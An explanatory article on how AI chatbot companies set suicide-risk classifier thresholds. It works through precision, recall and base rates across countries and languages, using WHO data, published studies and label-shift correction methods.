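# Setting suicide-risk detection thresholds across languages and countries

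## What a crisis classifier does and what its threshold decides

A crisis classifier is a model that scores a message or conversation for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Companies that run AI chatbots use these models to decide when to show a user a helpline, when to send a conversation to a human reviewer and, in some products, when to alert a parent or friend. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. That choice determines how many people in danger the system misses and how many others it acts on unnecessarily. Choosing a threshold is harder for a service with users in many countries, because suicidal messages are more common in some populations than in others and people express distress in different words.

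The message "I can't do this any more, I just want it to be over" could come from a student three days before their last exam or from someone who has thought about dying every night for a month. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, wrote in December 2025 that users' intentions in such conversations are "often genuinely ambiguous".

For example, a developer could send the message to the moderation service offered by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories of harmful content, plus a true-or-false flag. One category covers content in which the speaker expresses an intention to harm themselves. If the message scores 0.35 in that category, a developer with a threshold of 0.30 would show both senders a helpline, and a developer with a threshold of 0.50 would show it to neither. Because identical text gets an identical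 score, no threshold can show the helpline to only one of them. Telling the senders apart takes more information, such as the messages that came before.

OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions. It also warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so policies built on the scores may need recalibration. An unchanged threshold may therefore behave differently after an upgrade.

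### The basic measures

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 conversations and human experts then read all of them. The experts find real signs of risk in 20. (The numbers are an illustration, and real services see far lower rates.)

| | Real signs of risk | No real signs of risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 4 risk cases below the threshold are misses, and the 49 flagged cases without risk are false alarms. Four measures come straight out of the table:

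- Recall is the share of real risk cases that the system flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. Medicine calls this sensitivity.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without risk that the system flags: 49 of 980, or 5%. Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity, here 95%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 16 of 65, or about 25%. The medical name is positive predictive value.
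- The base rate is how common real risk is in the population in question: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

If 2% of cases involve risk, and a classifier detects 80% of those but also flags 5% of the cases without risk, about three in four of its flags are wrong. Among 1,000 cases, it would correctly flag 16 of the 20 with risk and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 without.

If the company lowers the threshold, the system might catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 196 of the 980. Recall rises to 95%, the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, and precision drops to about 9%. The base rate stays at 2% because it depends on the population, not the software. Moving the threshold can only trade misses against false alarms. To reduce both at once, a company needs better separation, meaning a classifier that places the scores of risk cases further from those of other cases.

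A calibrated score can be read as a probability, so about one in ten conversations that score 0.10 is a real crisis. A classifier can rank cases well without being calibrated. If every calibrated score and the threshold were halved, the system would flag exactly the same conversations, but a score of 0.10 would no longer mean a one-in-ten chance of a real crisis. OpenAI describes its moderation scores as the model's confidence that a category applies, which does not guarantee that they are calibrated.

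Confidence also differs from severity, so a score of 0.9 may be a good reason to believe that someone is expressing suicidal thoughts but a poor guide to how urgent the case is. For *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in suicidal crisis into four levels of severity. OpenAI's moderation service did well at separating the milder posts from the more severe ones, with an F1 of 0.860 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). When it had to sort the posts into all four levels, its average F1 across the levels was only 0.395, because it put too many posts in the most severe one.

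### Words, present danger and later death

Everything in the table depends on what "real signs of risk" means. The phrase can mean words that express suicidal thoughts, a person currently at risk, or a later suicide attempt or death. These targets overlap much less than one might expect.

Words are the easiest target to check, since a second reader can look at the same text, but researchers sometimes use the same label for different things. Krishnan and colleagues point out that "suicide content detection" can mean grading how harmful a post is as content, as one Korean dataset does, or grading the risk to its author, as theirs does. In *RSD-15K* (2025), a large dataset of social-media posts, the label "Attempt" marks any post that mentions a past attempt, whether or not its author has suicidal thoughts today. Krishnan and colleagues use the same word for a broader level that includes goodbyes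 and immediate plans. Neither label is a prediction of whether the author will attempt suicide. A developer who trained on one dataset and tested on the other would get a recall figure that is hard to interpret.

Deciding whether a person is at risk now takes clinical judgement, and text is only part of the evidence. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes how clinicians combine what a person says with recent losses, isolation, access to lethal means and, above all, past behaviour. People may state suicidal thoughts outright or imply them, for example by speaking of being a burden to others. Most AI systems have no access to the history that clinicians rely on most. A person's risk also changes, sometimes rising towards crisis and falling again within one conversation.

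A classifier can flag only what people write, and many people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell others about them. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, put that share at roughly 50 to 60%. Some of these people might confide in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a single case, in which a 29-year-old woman confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

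The link between expressing suicidal thoughts and later dying by suicide is even weaker. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. They treated the expression of suicidal thoughts as a test for later suicide, so the two-by-two table applies directly. Across all the studies, recall was 41% and the false-alarm rate was 14%. Outside psychiatric settings, where the comparison with chatbot users is closer, recall was 22% and the false-alarm rate was 4%. Precision there was 0.3%, meaning that about three of every thousand people who had expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide during the years of follow-up. Recall ranged from 0 to 97% across the studies, so the averages are imprecise, but true precision would have to be far higher than 0.3% to make a usable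 forecast.

Predicting suicide over a shorter period produces more false alarms for each correct prediction. If a patient will die by suicide in three months, a prediction that they will die within the next week counts as a false alarm. Teismann and colleagues used a model of people recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals to estimate about 77 false alarms per correct prediction over a year and about 4,600 over a single day. They note that, under current English clinical guidelines, staff should not sort patients into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide.

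Expressed suicidal thoughts still matter. Teismann and colleagues describe an approach in which the clinician responds to the severity of the patient's current condition, on the ground that doing nothing about a plausible threat to life is unacceptable. The same reasoning can justify showing a helpline banner to someone who writes that they want to die, whether or not they would ever have made an attempt.

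Chatbot classifiers, then, try to detect risk in what users write, but the public judges them by whether the person was in danger and whether the person died. The parents of Adam Raine, a California sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death* reports their allegations that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or redirected him to human help. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

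If the parents' figures are right, the classifier detected the suicidal language, and the dispute is over what should have followed. Good recall helps little if the response it triggers is weak. Chatbots' own replies show a similar gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the user's side. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. In most of those cases, the model still offered some route to help.

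### What the companies have deployed

On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small, separate classifier model over active conversations. When it flags one, a banner directs the user to helplines from ThroughLine, a firm that maintains a list of crisis services in more than 170 countries. A user in Britain might see the Samaritans, and one in Japan might see Life Link.

The classifier flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm as well as users who may be suicidal. Anthropic's protocol for these cases also includes users who want advice on helping someone else in distress, and its transparency page, updated in July 2026, still directs readers to that protocol. If a novelist sees the banner while drafting a chapter, the flag is correct by Anthropic's definition but a false alarm by a definition that counts only users at risk. The classifier's precision therefore depends on which definition is used,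 even when the flags are the same. The wide target seems sensible for a banner, which a novelist can ignore, but it would be harder to defend if a flag sent a message to the novelist's family.

Anthropic's December 2025 post gives results for Claude's replies. Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's newest large model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. Neither the post nor the protocol gives a recall or false-alarm rate for the classifier's banner. Both describe helplines that change with the user's country, but neither mentions changing the threshold by country.

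OpenAI has been more open about the trade-off between precision and recall. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it writes, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The cases OpenAI looks for are also rare. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

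OpenAI's other announcements show the same preference for catching more cases. Two months earlier, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company admitted that some content it should have blocked got through because a classifier underestimated its severity, and it promised to tune the thresholds. When it introduced alerts to the parents of teenagers, in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), it accepted that some would go out when there was no real danger and said this was better than staying silent. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar alert for adults, who can now name a friend or relative to receive it. Automated detection starts the process, but trained reviewers look at the case before any notice goes out, and OpenAI concedes that a notice may still not match what the person is going through.

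A week after that launch, OpenAI changed what the system looks at. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes requests that seem harmless alone but alarming alongside something the user wrote earlier, perhaps in another conversation. ChatGPT can now draw on "safety summaries", short factual notes about such earlier signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. In OpenAI's internal tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones. These tests measured the quality of replies to deliberately hard cases, so they do not show what share of real cases the system notices.

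The update does affect how to fill in the table. Saltz and Leibowicz list several possible units of analysis, from a single message through a conversation to a whole account. If a user hints at suicidal thoughts in five messages and the system flags only the fifth, recall for that user is 100% when counted by person but 20% when counted by message. Two companies could therefore publish accurate recall figures that can't be compared because they used different units.

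Krishnan and colleagues note that since January 2026 a California law has required operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods and refer users who express it to crisis services, with yearly reports from July 2027. Both the law and the classifiers rely on what users express.

### An English starting point

Most of this work is in English. Rein and colleagues wrote their benchmark in English, Krishnan and colleagues kept only English posts, and McHugh and colleagues searched only for studies published in English. Saltz and Leibowicz also focus their primer mainly on English and the United States, because the existing research and resources are mostly in English and most of the prominent AI companies are American. They prepared it for a March 2026 workshop in New York that brought together AI companies, clinicians and people with lived experience.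 They say that their recommendations may not apply equally everywhere and that adapting them will need wider linguistic and cultural input. The primer also cites a World Health Organization figure that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries.

That is a reasonable starting point, but a company that tunes a threshold on American messages in English and then uses it worldwide faces two problems.

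The first is that base rates differ. In a population where suicidal messages are rarer, the left-hand column of the table shrinks and the right-hand column grows, so precision falls even if the classifier works just as well.

The other difficulty is that people express distress differently, which changes the scores themselves. If people in a community express suicidal thoughts in a form that was scarce in the training data, their messages may score 0.2 where an English equivalent would score 0.6. Recall for that community drops even though the threshold is the same. The two problems can look alike to the company, because a country that produces few flags may have few suicidal messages or many that the classifier misses.

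## Which base rate matters: deaths, suicidal thoughts or messages

A company that gets few flags from a country needs an outside estimate of how common suicidal messages are there. The national suicide rate is the easiest figure to find, since the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes estimates for 183 countries. But that rate counts deaths in a year, not the messages that a crisis classifier scores.

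Suicide deaths and suicidal messages have very different base rates. UN News' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* gives WHO's worldwide estimate for 2021 as 8.9 suicides per 100,000 people, or about 0.17 per 100,000 in an average week. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 150 per 100,000, or nearly 900 times as many. A company that used the death rate as its base rate could underestimate the precision of its flags several hundredfold.

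A company might still use death rates in relative terms, scaling its own worldwide figure up for countries with higher suicide rates and down for countries with lower ones. That would work if the death rates were accurate and if countries with higher rates also had more people expressing suicidal thoughts, but the evidence for both is poor.

### What the death rates leave out

Regional differences in suicide rates look large enough to act on. In 2021 the rate was 11.5 per 100,000 people in Africa and 4.0 in the Eastern Mediterranean, a WHO region that includes Morocco, the Gulf states and Pakistan.

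WHO has to model many of these rates, though, because many countries lack good death records. According to WHO's *Suicide data*, only 86 of the 183 countries register deaths well enough for statisticians to use the records directly. The other 97 account for about 61% of the world's suicides. The countries with good records account for 99.6% of suicides in high-income countries but only 16.3% of those in low- and middle-income countries. A company that uses WHO's rate for a poorer country because it knows little about that country will therefore often get an estimate based on little local data.

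Better figures may take a while. In mid-2026, WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) still listed the estimates for 2023 as forthcoming. Nearly a third of countries have never sent WHO any data on causes of death, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026).

Even a country that records every death can undercount suicides, because someone has to decide that a death was a suicide. WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2025), a guide to registering these deaths, is for police officers, forensic doctors and coroners as well as the people who code the certificates. When officials misclassify a suicide, they most often record it as a death of undetermined intent, and sometimes as an accident, a homicide or a death of unknown cause. Stigma makes misclassification more likely, as do laws that make suicidal behaviour a crime, since they give families and doctors a strong reason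 to want the death recorded as an accident.

Renaud, MacNeil and colleagues (2022), in *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries*, count 35 low- and middle-income countries that punish suicide attempts, with penalties from small fines to prison. They write that criminalisation leads to under-reporting, and cite research that links it to higher suicide rates, particularly among women in less developed countries. A low official rate in a country with such a law is therefore weak evidence that few people there are suicidal. If WHO's estimate for the Eastern Mediterranean included only half of the suicides there, the real rate would be 8.0, close to the world average.

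### Suicidal thoughts follow a different pattern

Surveys of suicidal thoughts, which researchers call ideation, are closer than death rates to what a classifier detects. In the Global School-based Student Health Survey, an anonymous questionnaire that WHO developed with American and UN partners, students report whether they seriously considered attempting suicide in the past 12 months.

*Adolescent suicidal behaviours in 32 low- and middle-income countries* (McKinnon, Gariépy and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers from about 165,000 students, mostly aged 13 to 17. Three of the 32 countries were high-income. Overall, 16.2% of girls and 12.2% of boys reported suicidal thoughts, and national rates ranged from 5.1% in Indonesia to 28.1% in Zambia.

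The researchers then compared each country's rate of suicidal thoughts with its estimated death rate from self-harm among people aged 15 to 29. The correlation was 0.29 for males and 0.11 for females, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that one measure accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other for males and 1% for females.

The regional figures show how the regions' order changes between death rates and rates of suicidal thoughts. The death rate for the Americas comes from PAHO, WHO's regional office there, and the others come from UN News. The figures for suicidal thoughts cover only the countries that McKinnon and colleagues studied, none of which are in Europe.

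| WHO region | Suicides per 100,000 people, 2021 | Girls reporting ideation, 2003–2012 | Boys reporting ideation, 2003–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 11.5 | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Americas | 9.2 | 20.1% | 11.4% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 4.0 | 16.0% | 12.9% |
| South-East Asia and Western Pacific | 10.1 and 7.5 | 11.7% | 9.6% |

Africa has the highest figure in every column. But students in the Eastern Mediterranean reported more suicidal thoughts than students in South-East Asia and the Western Pacific, where suicide rates are about twice as high.

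The contrast between suicide deaths and suicidal thoughts is sharper in single countries. *Cross-national comparisons of adolescent mental health and suicidality in the Middle East* (Khalaf, Al Yazeedi and Alsharawneh, 2026) reports suicidal ideation rates of 21.9% in Oman and 18.3% in Kuwait from the same school survey. Kuwait's official suicide rate is under 3 per 100,000, according to Renaud and colleagues. Jamaica's is too, yet *Temporal trends and patterns in suicidal ideation among adolescents in 23 countries* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2025) found that 23.8% of Jamaican students aged 13 to 15 reported ideation in 2017.

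Suppose a company starts from a worldwide risk rate of 0.15% of users and scales it by regional suicide rates. It would expect to find risk in 0.19% of its African users and 0.07% of its Eastern Mediterranean users. It might then require a higher score before showing a helpline to someone in Oman than to someone in Malawi. But in the school surveys, about 22% of Omani students reported suicidal thoughts, compared with about 10% of Malawian students.

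### Why thoughts and deaths diverge

McKinnon and colleagues are not surprised by the weak correlation, because the death records are so poor. Random errors in either measure weaken a correlation, so the true one may well be stronger than 0.29. There are also reasons to expect a real gap between the two measures.

Where highly lethal means are easily available, an impulsive attempt is more likely to end in death. A country can therefore have a high suicide rate even if suicidal thoughts are not unusually common there. Renaud and colleagues suggest that easy access to such means contributes to suicides among adolescent girls in China and India. They also cite WHO surveys from 2001 to 2007, in which about 2% of people of all ages reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, in both richer and poorer countries. Of those people, 20.2% in the poorer countries and 15.1% in the richer ones had attempted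 suicide.

That 2% is a small fraction of the figures for school students, although the surveys used different methods. Suicidal thoughts are most common among the young, but many of the people who die by suicide are much older. IHME, a health statistics institute at the University of Washington, puts the average age at death by suicide in 2021 at 47. In the Americas, PAHO finds the highest suicide rates among older adults, particularly men aged 80 and over. Girls in the school surveys reported more suicidal thoughts than boys, while IHME estimates that 519,000 men and 227,000 women died by suicide in 2021.

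Survey results also depend on who is willing to answer. In the United Arab Emirates, 15.1% of students aged 13 to 15 reported suicidal thoughts in 2010 and 7.1% did in 2016, according to Jang and colleagues. But 98% of students answered the question in 2010, and 57% answered it in 2016. If roughly a quarter of those who skipped it in 2016 had seriously considered suicide, the rate among all students did not fall.

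Wording is harder to check. Countries adapt the questionnaire into local languages, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that wording and structure may differ between countries and years. A stronger or weaker translation of "seriously consider" will change who says yes. In Myanmar, reported ideation rose from 0.75% in 2007 to 9.1% in 2016. Some of that increase may be real, but suicidal thoughts seem unlikely to have become twelve times as common in nine years.

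The surveys are still useful because they show that suicidal thoughts can be common in places with few recorded suicides. But they can't provide the base rate for a message classifier, because a student who reports suicidal thoughts on an anonymous form may never mention them to a chatbot.

### No fixed link between expressed thoughts and later suicide

The meta-analysis by McHugh and colleagues suggests that a company can't work backwards from deaths to the number of people expressing suicidal thoughts, because the rate at which expressed thoughts lead to death isn't the same everywhere.

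Among current and former psychiatric patients, expressed suicidal ideation had a recall of 46% and a specificity of 81% as a test for later suicide. Outside psychiatric settings, recall was 22% and specificity was 96%. The association between expressed ideation and later suicide was still about equally strong in both groups. The odds of later suicide were 3.2 times as high for patients who had expressed ideation as for patients who hadn't, and 3.9 times as high outside psychiatric settings.

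Studies in which a higher share of people expressed suicidal thoughts tended to have higher recall and lower specificity. That share accounted for 58% of the variation in recall between studies. Together with whether the patients were in hospital care, it accounted for 79% of the variation in specificity.

Much of this follows arithmetically from how many people express suicidal ideation. Suicide is so rare that people who don't die by suicide make up nearly the whole population. If 22% of a population express ideation, about 22% of those who don't die by suicide do too, so specificity has to be about 78%. Recall rises as more people express ideation because a larger group will include more of the people who later die by suicide. If the odds ratio stayed at 3.4, the pooled value across all the studies, expressed ideation would identify about 15% of later suicides in a population where 5%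 of people express it, and about 49% in a population where 22% do.

Greater openness about suicidal thoughts therefore has the same effect as a lower threshold, catching more people who will die by suicide and more who won't. A company can't assume that even the odds ratio stays the same from one country to the next. It ranged from 0.28 to 81 in individual studies, and McHugh and colleagues had no data on how culture affects it.

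### The rate in a product's own traffic

The relevant base rate for a classifier is the share of the product's traffic in each language that expresses risk. Only the company can measure it, and few figures are public.

OpenAI published two base rates in October 2025, one for users and one for messages. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week given the more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The company warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and it expected the estimates to change along with its definitions, its methods and its users'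 behaviour.

These appear to be OpenAI's latest published figures, and they combine all languages. A company would see an overall rate of 0.15% if half its users wrote in a language with a rate of 0.25% and the other half in one with a rate of 0.05%.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* tracks usage among adults by primary language, the language in which a user writes the most messages. That rule suits a study of adoption but could mislead someone setting a threshold. A user in Manila might write mostly in English for work and in Tagalog at night. If she tells the chatbot in Tagalog that she wants to die, her case counts toward the English rate. A threshold needs rates sorted by the language of each message, since the classifier processes the text of the message.

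The company needs people to read some of the unflagged messages in each language as well as counting the flags, because a low count may only mean that the detector missed messages it should have flagged.

National statistics can't fill the gap, because a product's users are not a representative sample of a country. They have internet access and chose that product. A companion app probably receives more suicidal messages than a coding assistant does in the same city. A survey of schoolchildren also can't supply the base rate for a service for adults. Nor can one country's rate be applied to a whole language, since Arabic messages come from users in Oman, where 22% of students reported ideation, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khalaf and colleagues found 13%, and in cities such as Paris and Detroit.

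### Messages, conversations and users

OpenAI's two figures can't be converted into each other. One counts users and the other counts messages, and the message definition is wider because it includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan. Even under the same definition, changing the unit can change a rate severalfold.

Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot in one week. Each has six conversations and writes five messages in each, which makes 600,000 conversations and 3 million messages. Suppose also that 150 of them express suicidal thoughts. Each might do so in one long message or in ten short ones spread over two conversations.

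| Unit | One long message each | Ten short messages each |
|---|---|---|
| Users in a week | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Conversations | 0.025% | 0.05% |
| Messages | 0.005% | 0.05% |

The same number of people are at risk in both columns, but the rate per message is ten times as high in the second. If speakers of one language tend to put everything into one message and speakers of another send a line at a time, comparing rates per message will show a difference in risk that doesn't exist. The rate per message also falls when users send more messages about other things, so a popular new coding feature could lower it even if the same number of people were at risk.

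A rate per user has a similar weakness, because it depends on the length of the period measured. If the same 150 out of 100,000 users express suicidal thoughts every week, the rate over four weeks is still 0.15%, but if a different 150 do so each week, it is 0.6%. This is another reason not to compare a weekly figure from a chatbot with a survey that asks about the past year.

The base rate should be measured in the same unit as the system's decisions. A company that decides message by message whether to show a banner needs the rate per message, and one that sends whole accounts to a human reviewer once a week needs the rate per user per week. The false-alarm rate has to be in the same unit. If a classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a user who sends 30 harmless messages in a week still has about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm. At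 that rate, nearly 3,000 of the 100,000 users in the example would be wrongly flagged that week, compared with 150 who are at risk.

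## How a change in base rate changes precision and scores

Precision depends on recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate. As a share of all messages, correct flags equal recall times the base rate. False alarms equal the false-alarm rate times the share of messages without risk. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, which is a form of Bayes' rule:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

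If risk messages become rarer, a filter produces fewer correct flags but about as many false ones. A filter whose flags were nearly all correct in a test can therefore produce nearly all false flags once a company deploys it.

### A very accurate filter at realistic base rates

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter built by Verily, a California health-technology company that employs most of them. They used language models to write 1,800 English messages, and two clinicians labelled each one. Half were crisis messages, with 100 each for suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse and five other categories. The other half were about everyday health matters such as appointments, insurance bills and lab results.

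The filter is a large language model with a detailed prompt. It missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 others, for a recall of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992. Its precision in the test was 99%, but half the test messages were crises. The table applies the same recall and specificity to a million messages at lower base rates. The last two rows use OpenAI's estimated base rates for weekly users (0.15%) and messages (0.05%).

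| Base rate | Crisis messages | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 495,000 | 4,000 | 99% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 19,800 | 7,840 | 72% |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 1,485 | 7,988 | 16% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 495 | 7,996 | 6% |

The filter scores messages, so the last row is the closest match, although Verily's categories are broader than OpenAI's. The number of correct flags falls by a factor of 40 between the second row and the last, while the number of false alarms barely changes.

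Better recall would hardly improve precision. If the filter caught every crisis message, its precision at a base rate of 0.05% would be about 6%. For half its flags to be right, it would have to flag only about one in 2,000 harmless messages, instead of one in 125. A test with 900 harmless messages is too small to show whether a filter is that good, since such a filter would produce less than one false alarm on average.

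Even the 16% precision estimate is uncertain, because it is based on seven false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for specificity is 0.984 to 0.996, which gives a precision of about 9% to 27% at a base rate of 0.15%.

The harmless messages may also have been too easy to classify. A question about an insurance bill doesn't look much like a suicidal message, and the listed topics include no fiction, dark jokes or ordinary sadness. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. When Nelson and colleagues ran the filter on 794 mental-health messages from a public NVIDIA dataset, recall stayed high at 0.982 but specificity fell to 0.859. At that recall and specificity, precision is 12% at a base rate of 2% and about 1% at 0.15%.

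The study also compared Verily's filter with two general-purpose ones, OpenAI's moderation service and a model from NVIDIA. These are the results on the 1,800 simulated messages, with the precision that follows from them:

| Filter | Recall | Specificity | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 | 0.992 | 72% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 0.419 | 0.999 | 90% | 39% |
| NVIDIA | 0.759 | 0.756 | 6% | 0.5% |

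OpenAI's service has the best precision and the worst recall, with one false alarm and 523 misses. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both general filters, because their makers didn't design them to catch problems such as neglect or psychosis. On suicide messages alone, recall was 0.944 for Verily's filter, 0.762 for NVIDIA's and 0.675 for OpenAI's.

OpenAI's lead in precision is also uncertain. On the second dataset its specificity was 0.899, and Nelson and colleagues found no significant difference in specificity among the three filters. They conclude that even the best filters will produce many false alarms where crises are rare, and that people should review the flags. Whether a precision of 6% is acceptable depends on how serious a false alarm is compared with a miss.

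### An old problem in suicide research

Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate the limits of predicting any infrequent event. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that, a year later, Rosen and the psychologist Paul Meehl observed that their colleagues tended to confuse the probability of a sign given the diagnosis (recall) with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign (precision). This mistake is easy to repeat with a test set that is half crises, such as the one on which Verily's filter scored 99% for both recall and precision.

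For *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), Alex Pokorny followed 4,800 people admitted to a veterans' hospital and tried to identify those who would later attempt suicide or die by it. Many of his measures correlated with these outcomes, but none of his attempts to identify individuals worked. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that 96.3% of the patients he classed as high-risk were false alarms, while most of the patients who died by suicide had been classed as low-risk.

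Pokorny also calculated that a nearly perfect test, with 99% recall and 99% specificity, would have a precision of only 33% among his patients, whose suicide rate was 500 per 100,000. Carter and Spittal repeat the calculation in an editorial on suicide risk assessment and describe low prevalence as a ceiling on precision. Teismann and colleagues quote a more recent version, in which the 99% test has a precision of 96% in a group where 20% of people die by suicide, but only 1.3% in the general population of the United States, where the rate is 13 per 100,000.

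These studies tried to predict deaths, which are far rarer than suicidal messages, but the arithmetic is the same for a message classifier. The calculations all assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same when the base rate changes. This is plausible when one hospital ward has more suicidal patients than another, but much less so when the two populations write in different languages.

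### What happens to the score

A lower base rate also changes what a score means. Suppose a company calibrates its classifier in a country where 0.20% of messages express risk, so that 30 of every 100 messages scoring 0.30 there are real cases. In a country where 0.05% of messages express risk, fewer than 30 of every 100 messages scoring 0.30 are real cases, so the score is too high.

The correction is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 0.30 gives odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message expresses real risk are the product of two things:

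- The prior odds, which are the base rate written as odds.
- The strength of the evidence in the text, meaning how many times more often risk messages contain such text than other messages do.

If the strength of the evidence is the same in both countries, only the prior odds need replacing:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a version of this formula for any number of classes. In the example, the prior odds fall from 0.0020 to 0.0005, so the company multiplies each score's odds by about a quarter. Odds of 0.43 become 0.107, a probability of about 0.10. High scores fall by a smaller proportion, for example from 0.90 to 0.69.

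The correction keeps all the messages in the same order, so it can't improve separation. It has the same effect as moving the threshold. In the second country, requiring a corrected score of 0.30 is the same as requiring an original score of 0.63. People whose messages originally scored between 0.30 and 0.63 no longer get a flag, and some of them are at risk. So even a correct adjustment lowers recall, unless the company also lowers the threshold for corrected scores.

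The change is far larger for a classifier calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are crises. A score of 0.99 from that classifier corresponds to a probability of about 0.05 when the base rate is 0.05%. A company that reads the raw score as a probability would treat a message that is probably harmless as almost certainly a crisis.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

The correction requires the new base rate, which the company may not know. It could have people label messages from the new country, but at 0.05% they would have to read about 2,000 messages to find one case. Researchers have developed methods that estimate the base rate using only unlabelled messages and the classifier's output.

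Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use pneumonia to illustrate label shift, in which the frequency of each class changes but what its members look like does not. In their example, doctors train a model on chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. Months later, the model classifies 5% of patients as having it. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, it must have become more common. They consider label shift a reasonable assumption in many medical settings because diseases cause symptoms.

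One method works backwards from the number of flags. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% at home, and it flags 1,400 of a million messages in the new country. Harmless messages alone should produce about 1,000 false alarms. The remaining 400 flags should be 80% of the real cases, so there are about 500 real cases, a base rate of 0.05%. As a formula:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

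Saerens and colleagues describe this as the standard approach, and Lipton and colleagues trace it to epidemiology in the 1960s. Lipton and colleagues also prove that, under label shift, the estimate converges on the true value as the samples grow. The method uses only flags, so the scores don't need to be calibrated.

The alternative that Saerens and colleagues propose uses the scores themselves. It starts with the old base rate and goes through these steps:

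1. Correct every score in the new data for the current estimate of the base rate.
2. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate.
3. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

This method uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a technique for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. It needs scores that are at least roughly calibrated. Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers from two classes. When the true share of one class in the new data was 10%, the EM method estimated 14.7% and the flag-counting method 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when using the true share. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, the EM estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8%.

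Those errors are tolerable when the base rate is 10% or 20%, but at 0.05%, an error of even one percentage point would make the estimate useless. Flag counting has a similar weakness when cases are rare, because the expected number of false alarms it subtracts is larger than the number of real cases. In the example, if the false-alarm rate in the new country were 0.12% instead of the expected 0.10%, the estimated base rate would be 0.075%, which is 50% too high. If the false-alarm rate were 0.05%, the estimate would be negative.

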